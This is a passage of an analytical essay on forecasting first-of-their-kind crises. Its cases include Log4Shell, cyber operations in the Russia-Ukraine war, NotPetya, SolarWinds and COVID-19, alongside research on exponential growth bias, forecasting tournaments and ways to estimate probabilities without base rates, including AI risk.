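Sophos believes that the response to the Log4j flaw averted mass attacks, and compares it to the work programmers did before 2000 to fix the Y2K date bug. But it also offers a different explanation. Programs use Log4j in different ways, so attackers had to adapt the attack to each one, which made it slow to attack many targets.

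Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. The Board found that few organisations had responded as quickly as the flaw required, and that many still had unpatched systems seven months later. By late January, the number of vulnerable files on the computers Sophos protects had not changed. If patching had been the only thing preventing disaster, one would expect many disasters among organisations that had not patched. But the largest cloud services acted at once, and many of the remaining vulnerable files were on internal systems that attackers could not easily reach.

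The case of VMware Horizon, a program that lets employees use their office computers remotely, cannot separate the two explanations, because Horizon was both easier to attack and slower to fix. It was widely used and exposed to the internet, and attackers could reuse one automated attack against many copies. They exploited it on a large scale, and the hackers who entered the federal agency came in through it. Customers had to update each copy separately, which slowed the fix.

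Data on breaches among organisations that did and did not patch within a week could have shown whether prompt patching helped, but no one had collected the figures. Forecasters could also have made separate forecasts for patched and unpatched servers, as Boeken and colleagues propose for epidemics with and without distancing.

The most likely explanation is that experts were right about how easy the flaw was to exploit but overestimated how quickly attackers would use it to cause serious damage. Patching then removed many of the best targets, though nobody knows how much difference that made.

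### Predictions of a cyberwar in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of gathering troops on the border. Most of the predictions about cyberattacks date from those months, before the early window opened. They include:

- Government agencies and companies forecast a blitz of attacks on targets such as power plants and air traffic control, which would cripple the country, according to Givens and colleagues.
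- Jason Healey, a former White House cyber expert, expected that a state with real capabilities would for the first time "put it all on the line", as Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues (2022), in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why*, recall.
- Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, thought a cyberattack likely because it was cheap and had caused chaos in Georgia in 2008.
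- Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House doubted that sending tanks across the border would serve Russia's aims, and suggested missile strikes or "a destructive cyber onslaught" instead.

The last two come from *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Giles was wrong about the tanks, and the cyber onslaught was only one of the options he listed. Other predictions were closer to warnings. Res Publica's *Unpacking Russia's cyber nesting doll* (2025) quotes a Politico headline from weeks before the war saying that an invasion "could redefine cyber warfare", a claim that no outcome could have proved false.

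The fear of another cyberattack on Ukraine was reasonable. Russian hackers had briefly cut off power there twice, and late in 2021 the United States and Britain sent experts to help the government prepare for one, according to *The Ukrainian Cyberwar That Wasn't* (Manjoo, 2022).

Russia did carry out cyberattacks on Ukraine. In January hackers defaced about 70 government websites, and on 23 February data-destroying software appeared in Ukrainian government and commercial systems. Hours before the invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut more than 30,000 internet connections across Europe, including those of 5,000 wind turbines. But no attack crippled Ukraine, and a Ukrainian cyber official told reporters that even the Viasat attack had no significant impact there.

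### What the incident counts can support

CSIS identified 47 Russian cyber incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022, using Ukrainian government and Microsoft reports. The number of recorded attacks was 75% higher than before the war, but their average severity was lower. Most disrupted services, about a fifth were espionage, and only four targeted the military.

The study also gives a base rate, counting 28 Russian cyber campaigns against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020. None scored above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means mass deaths, and none did lasting physical damage. Of 113 Russian campaigns against all rivals, one won a political concession. A forecaster who started from those figures would have doubted that hackers could defeat Ukraine. The obvious objection in early 2022 was that Russia had never fought a war on this scale in the internet age, so the earlier campaigns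 might not be a good guide.

CSIS assumes that known incidents are representative of the rest, which is doubtful because the best intrusions are the hardest to detect. The fall in severity could also come from better detection. Suppose Russia carries out 10 serious and 40 minor attacks in each period, and defenders find all the serious ones but only 10 of the minor ones before the war and 25 during it. Recorded attacks then rise by 75%, from 20 to 35, and their average severity falls, although Russia has done nothing differently. Microsoft and many other companies watched Ukrainian networks much more closely once the war began, so better detection probably explains some of the change.

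Totals also varied widely depending on how attacks were counted. CSIS's *The Hidden War in Ukraine* reports that Microsoft counted more than 200 attacks by 8 April and that Ukrainian officials counted 65 on critical infrastructure in a single week of March. Another Microsoft count was close to 40 destructive attacks, according to a summary on the website Russia Matters. A forecasting question about the number of cyberattacks would have needed careful resolution criteria.

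### Why the decisive attack did not come

Lonergan and colleagues published their explanation on 7 March, eleven days after the invasion. Technology companies and Western cyber teams were helping defend Ukraine, which had also prepared, for example by using old wired telephones for military communications. Website defacements and similar attacks are easy but achieve little, while shutting down an air-defence system by hacking takes years of preparation. Shelling a power substation is also much simpler than hacking it.

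They added that cyber operations were unlikely to produce the game-changing moment many had anticipated. This was an early forecast, though without a probability, and it has held up. In December 2022 Bateman (2022), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that Russian cyber operations had apparently had little military impact. The forecast was fairly easy to make by 7 March, after eleven days without a decisive attack. But academic researchers had been sceptical about decisive cyberattacks for years before the war, so it was not just hindsight.

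CSIS considers several explanations. Defenders may now have the advantage in cyberspace. Security companies may have exaggerated what Russia could do. Russia may have been saving its best malware for a war with the West, since missiles could destroy Ukrainian power stations anyway. Or it may have put its effort into propaganda abroad. Benjamin Jensen, who co-wrote the March article, is also a fellow at CSIS, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

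These explanations imply different forecasts for the next war. If defenders won because they were well prepared, a less prepared country could still suffer badly. If missiles were more convenient, cyberattacks matter most where the attacker does not want to use missiles. If Russia was holding back, a bigger attack may still come. CSIS acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data whether the attacks were milder because Russia chose milder ones or because Ukraine stopped the worse ones.

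### The reply that people had missed the cyberwar

Some specialists disputed the growing view that Russia's cyberattacks in the war had been paltry or nonexistent. In *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar*, published in Foreign Affairs on 6 April 2022, the NATO analysts David Cattler and Daniel Black called cyber operations "Russia's biggest military success to date" in the war. They argued that Russia had attacked command centres, logistics and emergency services to spread confusion and win quickly. Three weeks earlier, in *Why You Haven't Heard About the Secret Cyberwar in Ukraine*, Thomas Rid, a historian of cyber conflict, had also called it misleading to claim that there was no cyberwar.

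They were right that the early verdicts were premature. When Manjoo's article appeared on 11 March, hackers from Russian military intelligence had already planted malicious software in a Ukrainian power company, which they would try to use in April. Ukraine announced on 13 April that it had foiled the attack. A year after the invasion, *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023), from the London research institute IISS, still described the targets and impacts of Russian cyber operations as "largely inscrutable" to outsiders.

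The two sides also define success differently. Cattler and Black credit Russia with attacking a wide range of targets in support of its invasion. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* measures success by whether an attack helped Russia occupy the country and remove its government, and counts the Viasat attack as a failure. By that measure almost any cyberattack in a failed invasion is a failure, even one that works perfectly. The disagreement persisted, and CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) collects descriptions from the first year and a half of the war that include "game changer" and "world's first full-scale cyberwar".

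Even if much of the cyberwar was hidden, the boldest predictions were still wrong. Analysts had predicted that hackers would cripple the country, and Ukrainians would have noticed weeks of nationwide blackouts. Secrecy can hide spying and failed attacks, but these predictions were about neither. A question such as "Will a cyberattack cut power to at least a million Ukrainians by 21 April?" would have been easy to settle, and the answer would have been no.

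### NotPetya and SolarWinds

Early assessments of Log4Shell and the invasion were exaggerated, but the early figures for the NotPetya attack were far too low. On 27 June 2017 Russian hackers released NotPetya, software that destroyed data and spread between computers by itself. They aimed it at Ukrainian companies, but it quickly reached businesses around the world. The first damage figures came from individual victims. In August the Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at $200 million to $300 million. A White House estimate that became public the next year put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

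Maersk's estimate covered only its own losses, so it was not mistaken, but those losses were 2% to 3% of the eventual total. Many other victims were private firms or public bodies with no duty to publish theirs. The figures published that summer therefore added up to only part of the damage. The total is itself a rough official estimate, so it is uncertain how much the published figures missed.

The early figure for the SolarWinds breach was too high. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, the company's program for managing networks. When the breach became public in December 2020, SolarWinds told US regulators that up to about 18,000 customers might have installed the altered software. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or roughly one in 165 of those customers.

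SolarWinds had counted every organisation the hackers could have reached, but many people read its figure as a count of victims. The hackers were spies who wanted only a few of those organisations. The later count of victims may be too low, since spies try to leave no trace. CISA's estimate that Log4Shell affected hundreds of millions of devices was also a count of exposed machines, which is weak evidence of how many attackers would use.

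### Why the errors run in both directions

Early COVID-19 forecasts were mostly too low, because infections were multiplying and people underestimate fast growth. A virus infects whoever it can reach, so last week's growth is a useful guide to next week's. Cyberattacks spread this way only when the software copies itself, as NotPetya did, and then it can spread worldwide in hours, leaving almost no time for a forecast. In most other campaigns, attackers choose each target, so the number of victims depends on what the attackers want and how much work each target takes.

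Spies choose few targets and try to stay hidden. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency want as many computers as possible but do little damage to each. Using the SolarWinds ratio of one in 165 as a base rate would therefore give an estimate that is far too low for a criminal campaign and probably too high for some spying operations. For all these campaigns, and for AI-enabled attacks, forecasters need to estimate how many systems are exposed, who wants to attack them, and what those attackers would do once inside.

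Attackers can also wait, so a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than falling case numbers are in an epidemic. A month after Log4Shell became public, Easterly said CISA had seen no significant intrusions, but warned that sophisticated attackers might already be inside networks, waiting for defenders to relax, according to The Record's *CISA director*. The article cites the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which hackers took data on more than 100 million people several months after a flaw in another common piece of software became known. In The Record's *Most attackers lose interest in Log4Shell* (2022), a researcher says the surge in attacks ended in the last days of December 2021. The hackers who breached the federal agency got in about a month or two later.

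## Experiments on judging fast growth and rare events

McAndrew and Reich's experts guessed too low in March 2020, but the reason is unclear. They may have misjudged how fast infections multiply, expected the epidemic to slow, or failed to foresee the growth in testing. Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying one crisis, but in an experiment they know the right answer and can change one thing at a time, such as how they present the data.

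### Extending a growing series

People tend to underestimate anything that multiplies at a steady rate. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In a classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

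Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980. Someone who extends the last step in a straight line adds 93 a year and expects 613.

| Year | Correct value | Straight line | A fifth of the true exponent |
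|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 403 | 241 | 181 |
| 1977 | 1,097 | 334 | 221 |
| 1978 | 2,981 | 427 | 270 |
| 1979 | 8,103 | 520 | 330 |
| 1980 | 22,026 | 613 | 403 |

The last column shows roughly what a typical participant in 1975 would have answered. Timmers and Wagenaar summarise those answers with a formula in which people correctly multiply the latest figure by a constant each year, but use only about a fifth of the true exponent. In this example the figure should grow by a factor of 2.72 a year (e¹), and people act as if it grew by a factor of 1.22 (e^0.2). Those who saw a graph instead of numbers used only about 4% of the exponent, which gives 181 in 1980. The straight line does better here than the typical participant, whose guesses curve upwards far too gently, although psychologists often describe the mistake as thinking in straight lines.

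Later experiments found the same bias. In Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene's *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), 521 people extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy, as early case counts always are. Waiting for more data may not help much, since people who saw more points did no better in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

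Timmers and Wagenaar found that inverting the series helped, for example by reporting the shrinking area of land per person instead of a rising population. They gave 35 students at Utrecht 30 seconds for each of 21 falling series. The median student used 54% to 65% of the true exponent, and the best quarter were about right. Most of the fall in such a series happens in the part people have already seen, and the series can't go below zero. The sample was small, though, and Timmers and Wagenaar compared it with the 1975 results rather than with a control group of their own.

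### Coronavirus case counts

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed how many US cases there had been on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

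The other two studies tested corrections. In one, a randomly chosen group first read three sentences saying that people often imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week then curved upwards more, though still less than the real figures. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then guessed the number 15 days ahead. Half of them also made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final guesses were about 2.7 times as high as the other half's. Both corrections also slightly increased support for social distancing.

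Higher guesses are not necessarily better forecasts, and Lammers and colleagues did not report whether the intermediate steps brought people closer to the outcome. The US had about 166,000 cases on 30 March. Five more doublings, a 32-fold increase, would have produced 5.3 million by 14 April, almost nine times the real figure. The growth rate had fallen, so even someone who did the arithmetic correctly would have been badly wrong.

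Another set of experiments shows the effect of this slowdown. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) asked people on 28 March to forecast the case count three, six and nine days ahead. On average, the 770 people whose answers they analysed expected 270,000 cases by 5 April, but the actual figure was 341,000. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 7 April with newer data, the nine-day forecast was 752,000, above the actual figure of 678,000.

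News coverage might have made people more alarmed by April, so Fansher and colleagues showed both sets of figures to a new group as data from a hypothetical country. This group also underestimated growth while it was fast and overestimated it once it had slowed. The shape of the curve therefore probably caused the errors. Forecasts of mpox cases in 2022 were likewise too low at first and too high later.

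These errors were much smaller than those in the 1975 experiment, partly because the forecasts covered only nine days and growth was already slowing. Fansher and colleagues also excluded 400 of the 1,198 people in the first experiment for forecasting that a running total would fall. The public as a whole must have been considerably worse at the task than the people who remained.

### Changing how people see the numbers

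Fansher and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the case counts in a table, a line graph or plain text. Those with tables made more accurate forecasts than those with graphs in all three experiments. Those with graphs were mostly more confident.

People seem to estimate exponential growth better from doubling times than from growth rates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, about 230 people estimated the spread of a disease. One group learned that cases were growing by 26% a day. Their median guess was 15,000 cases, against a correct answer of about 1 million, and 90% guessed too low. Another group learned that cases were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. People underestimated most when asked how many cases a slower growth rate would prevent. The true figure was nearly a million, but the median answer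 was 8,600 with growth rates and 82,000 with doubling times. An official with this bias would underrate early action even after seeing an accurate forecast.

The evidence on logarithmic graphs, which turn steady exponential growth into a straight line, is mixed. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Guesses from logarithmic graphs were close to correct when the virus grew by about 31% a day, while guesses from ordinary graphs were too low. But in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, a study of about 2,000 people, those shown ordinary graphs made better predictions, and those shown logarithmic graphs guessed unreasonably high.

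Both results could be right if logarithmic graphs simply raise people's guesses. Higher guesses are more accurate when growth continues at the same rate and less accurate when it slows, so people still have to judge how long the growth will last, whichever type of graph they see.

### Starting from the latest figure

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. In an experiment from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a few seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in reverse order. The answer is 40,320. People seem to multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards, but not nearly enough.

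A forecaster in an outbreak might do the same with the latest case count, as McAndrew and colleagues suggested for mpox. The laboratory evidence for this is indirect, because someone who underestimates the growth rate will also give a number too close to the latest one. Timmers and Wagenaar varied the starting figure from about 1,000 to 625,000 while keeping some of the growth rates the same. People's predictions rose almost exactly in proportion to the starting figure. This suggests that people were right to multiply the latest figure but chose too small a multiplier.

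People may underreact to facts in general, not only to fast growth. In 30 experiments on economic decisions, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024, *Behavioral Attenuation*) found that people usually respond too little to the facts. This was true of every problem that had a correct answer. In 93% of the experiments, the less certain people were, the less they responded. If forecasters behave similarly, they will adjust least in a new kind of crisis, when they are least certain. Economists' slow revisions in 2008 would fit this account, although publishing schedules and stale data could also explain them.

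The most promising remedy is to ask for intermediate guesses, as Lammers and colleagues did. Participants made four, each starting from the one before, so they never had to make one large jump from the latest figure. A forecasting platform could easily require such guesses.

### Training and teamwork

The largest experiments on forecasting skill come from the Good Judgment Project, the academic forerunner of the company Good Judgment. From 2011 it competed against other university teams in four years of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd by training people, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams of superforecasters, and combining forecasts more cleverly.

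Training was tested most clearly. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared trained forecasters with a control group in each of the four years. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. It encouraged forecasters to use reference classes and to average estimates when they had several (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

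This is an excellent improvement for an hour, but it changes any one forecast only slightly. If an event happens, a forecast of 45% has a Brier score of 0.30. An 11% improvement would bring the score to 0.27, the same as for a forecast of 48%. The same improvement would have raised Good Judgment's 3% forecast about COVID-19 cases to about 8%, which is still far too low.

Forecasters in teams that shared information and debated their reasons also did better. The evidence for the elite teams is weaker because the project filled them with the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, who would probably have done well anyway. Selection is also a problem in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which links accuracy to spending longer on a question and updating more often. Nobody assigned people to update more often, so perhaps good forecasters were just more interested.

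Most of the tournament questions had precedents. One, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, and forecasters could look at past elections with a dominant candidate. Training people to use base rates helps when there are good ones. In February 2020, the same habit might have led a forecaster to compare COVID-19 with SARS and reach a reassuring answer. The trials didn't test whether training also helps people notice when a reference class no longer fits, as Barro did for the New York Fed during the financial crisis.

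### Rare events and questions that never settle

Researchers could score the tournament questions because most of them settled within months and a fair number of the events happened. Very small probabilities are much harder to test. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than that of a forecaster who says 0.1%. A thousand independent questions of this kind would produce one disaster on average, so a researcher would need many thousands to tell the two forecasters apart.

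Some important questions can never be resolved, such as how many lives a national mask mandate would have saved. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward good forecasts on such questions. Organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two panels that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other panel's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who believes the other panel is careful and well informed should expect it to reach the right answer, and so should try to work out what that is.

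People rewarded for agreeing with each other might all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could do serious modelling and say 500 million, search the web and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. Once all three give the same answer, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too. This assumes that people who do the modelling reach similar answers.

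Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers later became known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, prizes went to people chosen at random. The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better.

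| Group | Central forecasts | Forecasts of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for Brier scores | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

For central forecasts, matching the panel worked as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than random prizes. For whole ranges, matching the panel was slightly but significantly worse than ordinary scoring, which is a drawback in a crisis, when the upper end of the range matters most. The questions were also easy to research, and participants knew that the panel had a good record on similar questions.

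In August 2020, half a year into the pandemic, Karger and colleagues used the method to compare COVID-19 policies. Two teams, with 22 skilled forecasters in total, estimated US deaths with no sudden change of policy and under each of 13 alternative policies, such as closing universities or banning large gatherings. The forecasters had to assume that the government would adopt each policy immediately. Otherwise they might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying.

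The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of mask rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000. Some of the rankings fit later research, which also found weak effects for contact tracing and for bans on only the largest gatherings. Later studies found less evidence for stay-at-home orders, though most of the orders studied were looser than the one the forecasters considered.

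Agreement between panels doesn't prove that either is right. In March 2020, experts and computer models gave similar estimates of undetected infections, and both were far too low. The only part of the exercise that could be checked was also too low. The median forecast for US deaths without policy changes was 280,000 for 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. There was no control group, so it's unclear whether forecasters with ordinary incentives would have done better.

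Reciprocal scoring may be at its weakest in the first weeks of an unprecedented crisis. Suppose that in February 2020 a forecaster had put the chance of 200,000 COVID-19 cases at 30% but expected the other panel to say 3%. In Karger and colleagues' model, people report a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. If winning the prize mattered three times as much to this forecaster as reporting the truth, they would report about 10%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased and that each person expects the others to have reached a similar view. But early in a crisis, the few people who see the danger often know that others don't.

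### Experiments during a real crisis

None of these experiments randomly assigned experienced forecasters to different methods at the start of an unprecedented crisis and then scored the results. The experiments by Lammers and colleagues and by Fansher and colleagues came closest, but they tested members of the public when the epidemic was already well under way in the United States.

A forecasting platform could run such an experiment if it prepared in advance. In January 2020, Good Judgment Open could have shown WHO's figures to half of its 831 forecasters as plain totals and to the other half as doubling times, separately for China and the rest of the world. With about 400 people in each group, it would have had a good chance of detecting even a fairly small difference. But anything that raised forecasts would have looked like an improvement in that pandemic, so the platform would have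 to repeat the experiment in outbreaks that stayed small to learn whether the display improved people's judgement or only made them more pessimistic.

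## Ways to estimate a probability when there is no base rate

The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to look for base rates, but someone forecasting a first-of-its-kind AI incident may find no past cases to count. An event with no past cases can still happen, and forecasters can estimate its probability in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption in place of the missing data.

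### Counting quiet months

The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event could have happened in each of n periods and never did, the chance that it happens at least once in the next k periods is k/(n + k + 1). *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives the example of someone who was late to their first two meetings. The chance that they will be on time for the third is 1/(2 + 1 + 1), or 25%.

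The rule assumes that the event has the same chance of happening in every period, independently of the others, and that before seeing any evidence the forecaster considers every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average probability of n quiet periods is then 1/(n + 1), and that of n + k quiet periods is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k more quiet periods follow the first n, and subtracting that from 1 gives Laplace's formula.

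Suppose that in December 2026 someone wants to estimate the chance of a new kind of AI-enabled attack within six months. They have to decide when the attack first became possible.

| Start of the count | Months | Chance within six months, if it has never happened | Chance of another within six months, if the first was this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, if only recent AI agents could do it | 12 | 32% | 54% |
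| December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release | 48 | 11% | 21% |
| December 2006, when software that learns from data was already on sale | 240 | 2% | 5% |

The estimate depends mostly on the starting date. Starting in 2006 makes the risk look too low because it includes years in which nobody could have carried out the attack. But a forecaster who wants a high number can always get one by starting from the latest breakthrough.

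The last column applies the same assumptions after a first case. If the record is long, one event roughly doubles the estimated chance of another in the next six months. This is the estimate that matters in the first weeks of a crisis, but it is probably too low when other attackers can copy the method, because the events are then not independent.

The assumption that all values are equally likely is also odd. With no record at all, the rule gives a 50% chance that the event happens in the first period. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out that it would have given George Washington even odds of resigning. Replacing the 1 in the formula with a larger number, such as 19, makes the chance in the first month 5%, and the three results become 16%, 8% and 2%. The result for the shortest record changes most, so the starting assumption matters most for the newest kinds of event.

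A constant monthly chance is hard to believe for AI, because the systems keep improving and more people use them. A forecaster could count uses instead of months. If use doubles every six months, the next six months will contain about as much use as all previous history, and the rule gives between 50% and 57% for all three starting dates, so the choice of date hardly matters. However, the forecaster must assume that each use is equally dangerous.

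### Averaging several reference classes

During the financial crisis, Barro offered the New York Fed a reference class that fitted better than the one it had been using. When no class fits well, a forecaster can average several. Freitas-Groff does this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. The same method can be applied to less extreme outcomes, such as a new kind of cyberattack.

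| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Average over 50 years | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinctions (none so far) | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% | 0.00000002% to 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
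| Other proposed extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, bioterrorism and so on | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The average for new species is more than 1,000 times the average for other extinction threats. The figures for earlier inventions come from a variant of Laplace's rule because no invention has ever wiped out humanity.

Estimates based on the same historical facts also vary widely with how the class is defined. Half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only newly intelligent species in the class. It falls to 6% if the class includes all eight living species of great ape, seven of which caused no extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, and to 0.1% if it includes all 450 or so primate species.

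Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, lowers the weight of estimates that largely repeat each other, and occasionally raises one on intuition. The species class ends up with the most weight, followed by other extinction threats. These weights are judgements, and readers can change them in a spreadsheet. They matter a lot because the class with the highest estimate dominates an ordinary average. Splitting the weight evenly between species and extinction threats gives 3.3%, while giving species a quarter gives 1.7%.

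The type of average matters even more. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high cancel out. For 6.7% and 0.005%, the ordinary average is 3.3% and the geometric mean is about 0.2%. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's ordinary average is 3.8% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. An ordinary average, like a linear pool of experts, makes sense to someone who thinks that one of the classes is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean suits someone who sees each class as a noisy measurement of the same quantity. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest figure. Freitas-Groff stresses that the exercise is rough, and one of its geometric means must be wrong, because it is higher than every estimate that went into it.

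Critics call arguments of this kind "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps putting forward the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range. The exercise also shows what a high or low estimate depends on, in this case whether AI will treat humans as humans have treated other animals. That is useful in an argument, but Freitas-Groff's overall range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is not much help with a decision.

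### Breaking the event into steps

A forecaster who can't find past cases of an event may still find some for its parts. If the event needs several steps, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. If it could happen by several routes, the forecaster adds their probabilities and subtracts any overlap. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* uses the second method to estimate the chance that Biden would finish his term. It puts the chance of death from natural causes at 10.5%, assassination at 3.5%, and resignation, removal or the end of the presidency at 2%. The total of 16% leaves an 84% chance of finishing, close to the simpler estimates.

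Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is easy to get wrong, because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has three steps, and that half of the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds 50% of the time, and multiplying those averages gives a 12.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is 36.5%, because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly experts.

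*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, worked in four stages.

1. For each kind of attack, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage in dollars a year. They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
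2. They filled in the model for attackers who get no real help from AI, relying on crime statistics, case studies and a specialist's review.
3. They asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from a test of hacking skill. People can run such tests on any new system, so the model can also describe AI that doesn't exist yet.
4. They combined the answers by simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The result is an equal-weight linear pool of the experts' views of the total damage.

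Murray and colleagues used human experts for one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then estimate again. Experts in a traditional Delphi study are anonymous, but these met in an online workshop led by superforecasters. Nine of the 43 specialists invited took part, and each had to make about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight models, the team asked an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds.

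People and AI-simulated experts both answered the ransomware questions. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the people's on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the people's. The people's estimates of how much AI would add to the total damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

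Errors compound when a model multiplies its inputs. If someone estimates three quantities at half their true values, the product is an eighth of what it should be. If four quantities are each off by a factor of two, the product is off by a factor of 16 when all the errors go the same way, and typically by about four when their directions are random, because random errors partly cancel. Errors that people share do not cancel, and in March 2020 most of McAndrew and Reich's experts were wrong in the same direction.

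Adding steps can also make a forecast look more solid than it is. Ten estimates that are each 10% too high multiply to a result 2.6 times too high, though an error that small would be hard to notice in any one of them. Leaving out paths to the event makes the result too low, and Murray and colleagues' models include only one path for each attack.

AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models but, oddly, reduced it in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the figures they started from. This cut off the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average. One of the human experts gave a figure a third of the starting value, apparently without considering that value.

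Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also describe a deeper problem with first-of-kind incidents. Their method starts from a world without AI and estimates how much AI adds. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the number of attackers and the number of attempts both start at zero, and no multiplier can raise them. A threat that nobody has thought of won't be in the model. The method is therefore best at forecasting more, or more damaging, attacks of kinds that already exist.

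### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and they think people forecasting extinction from AI have none of these.

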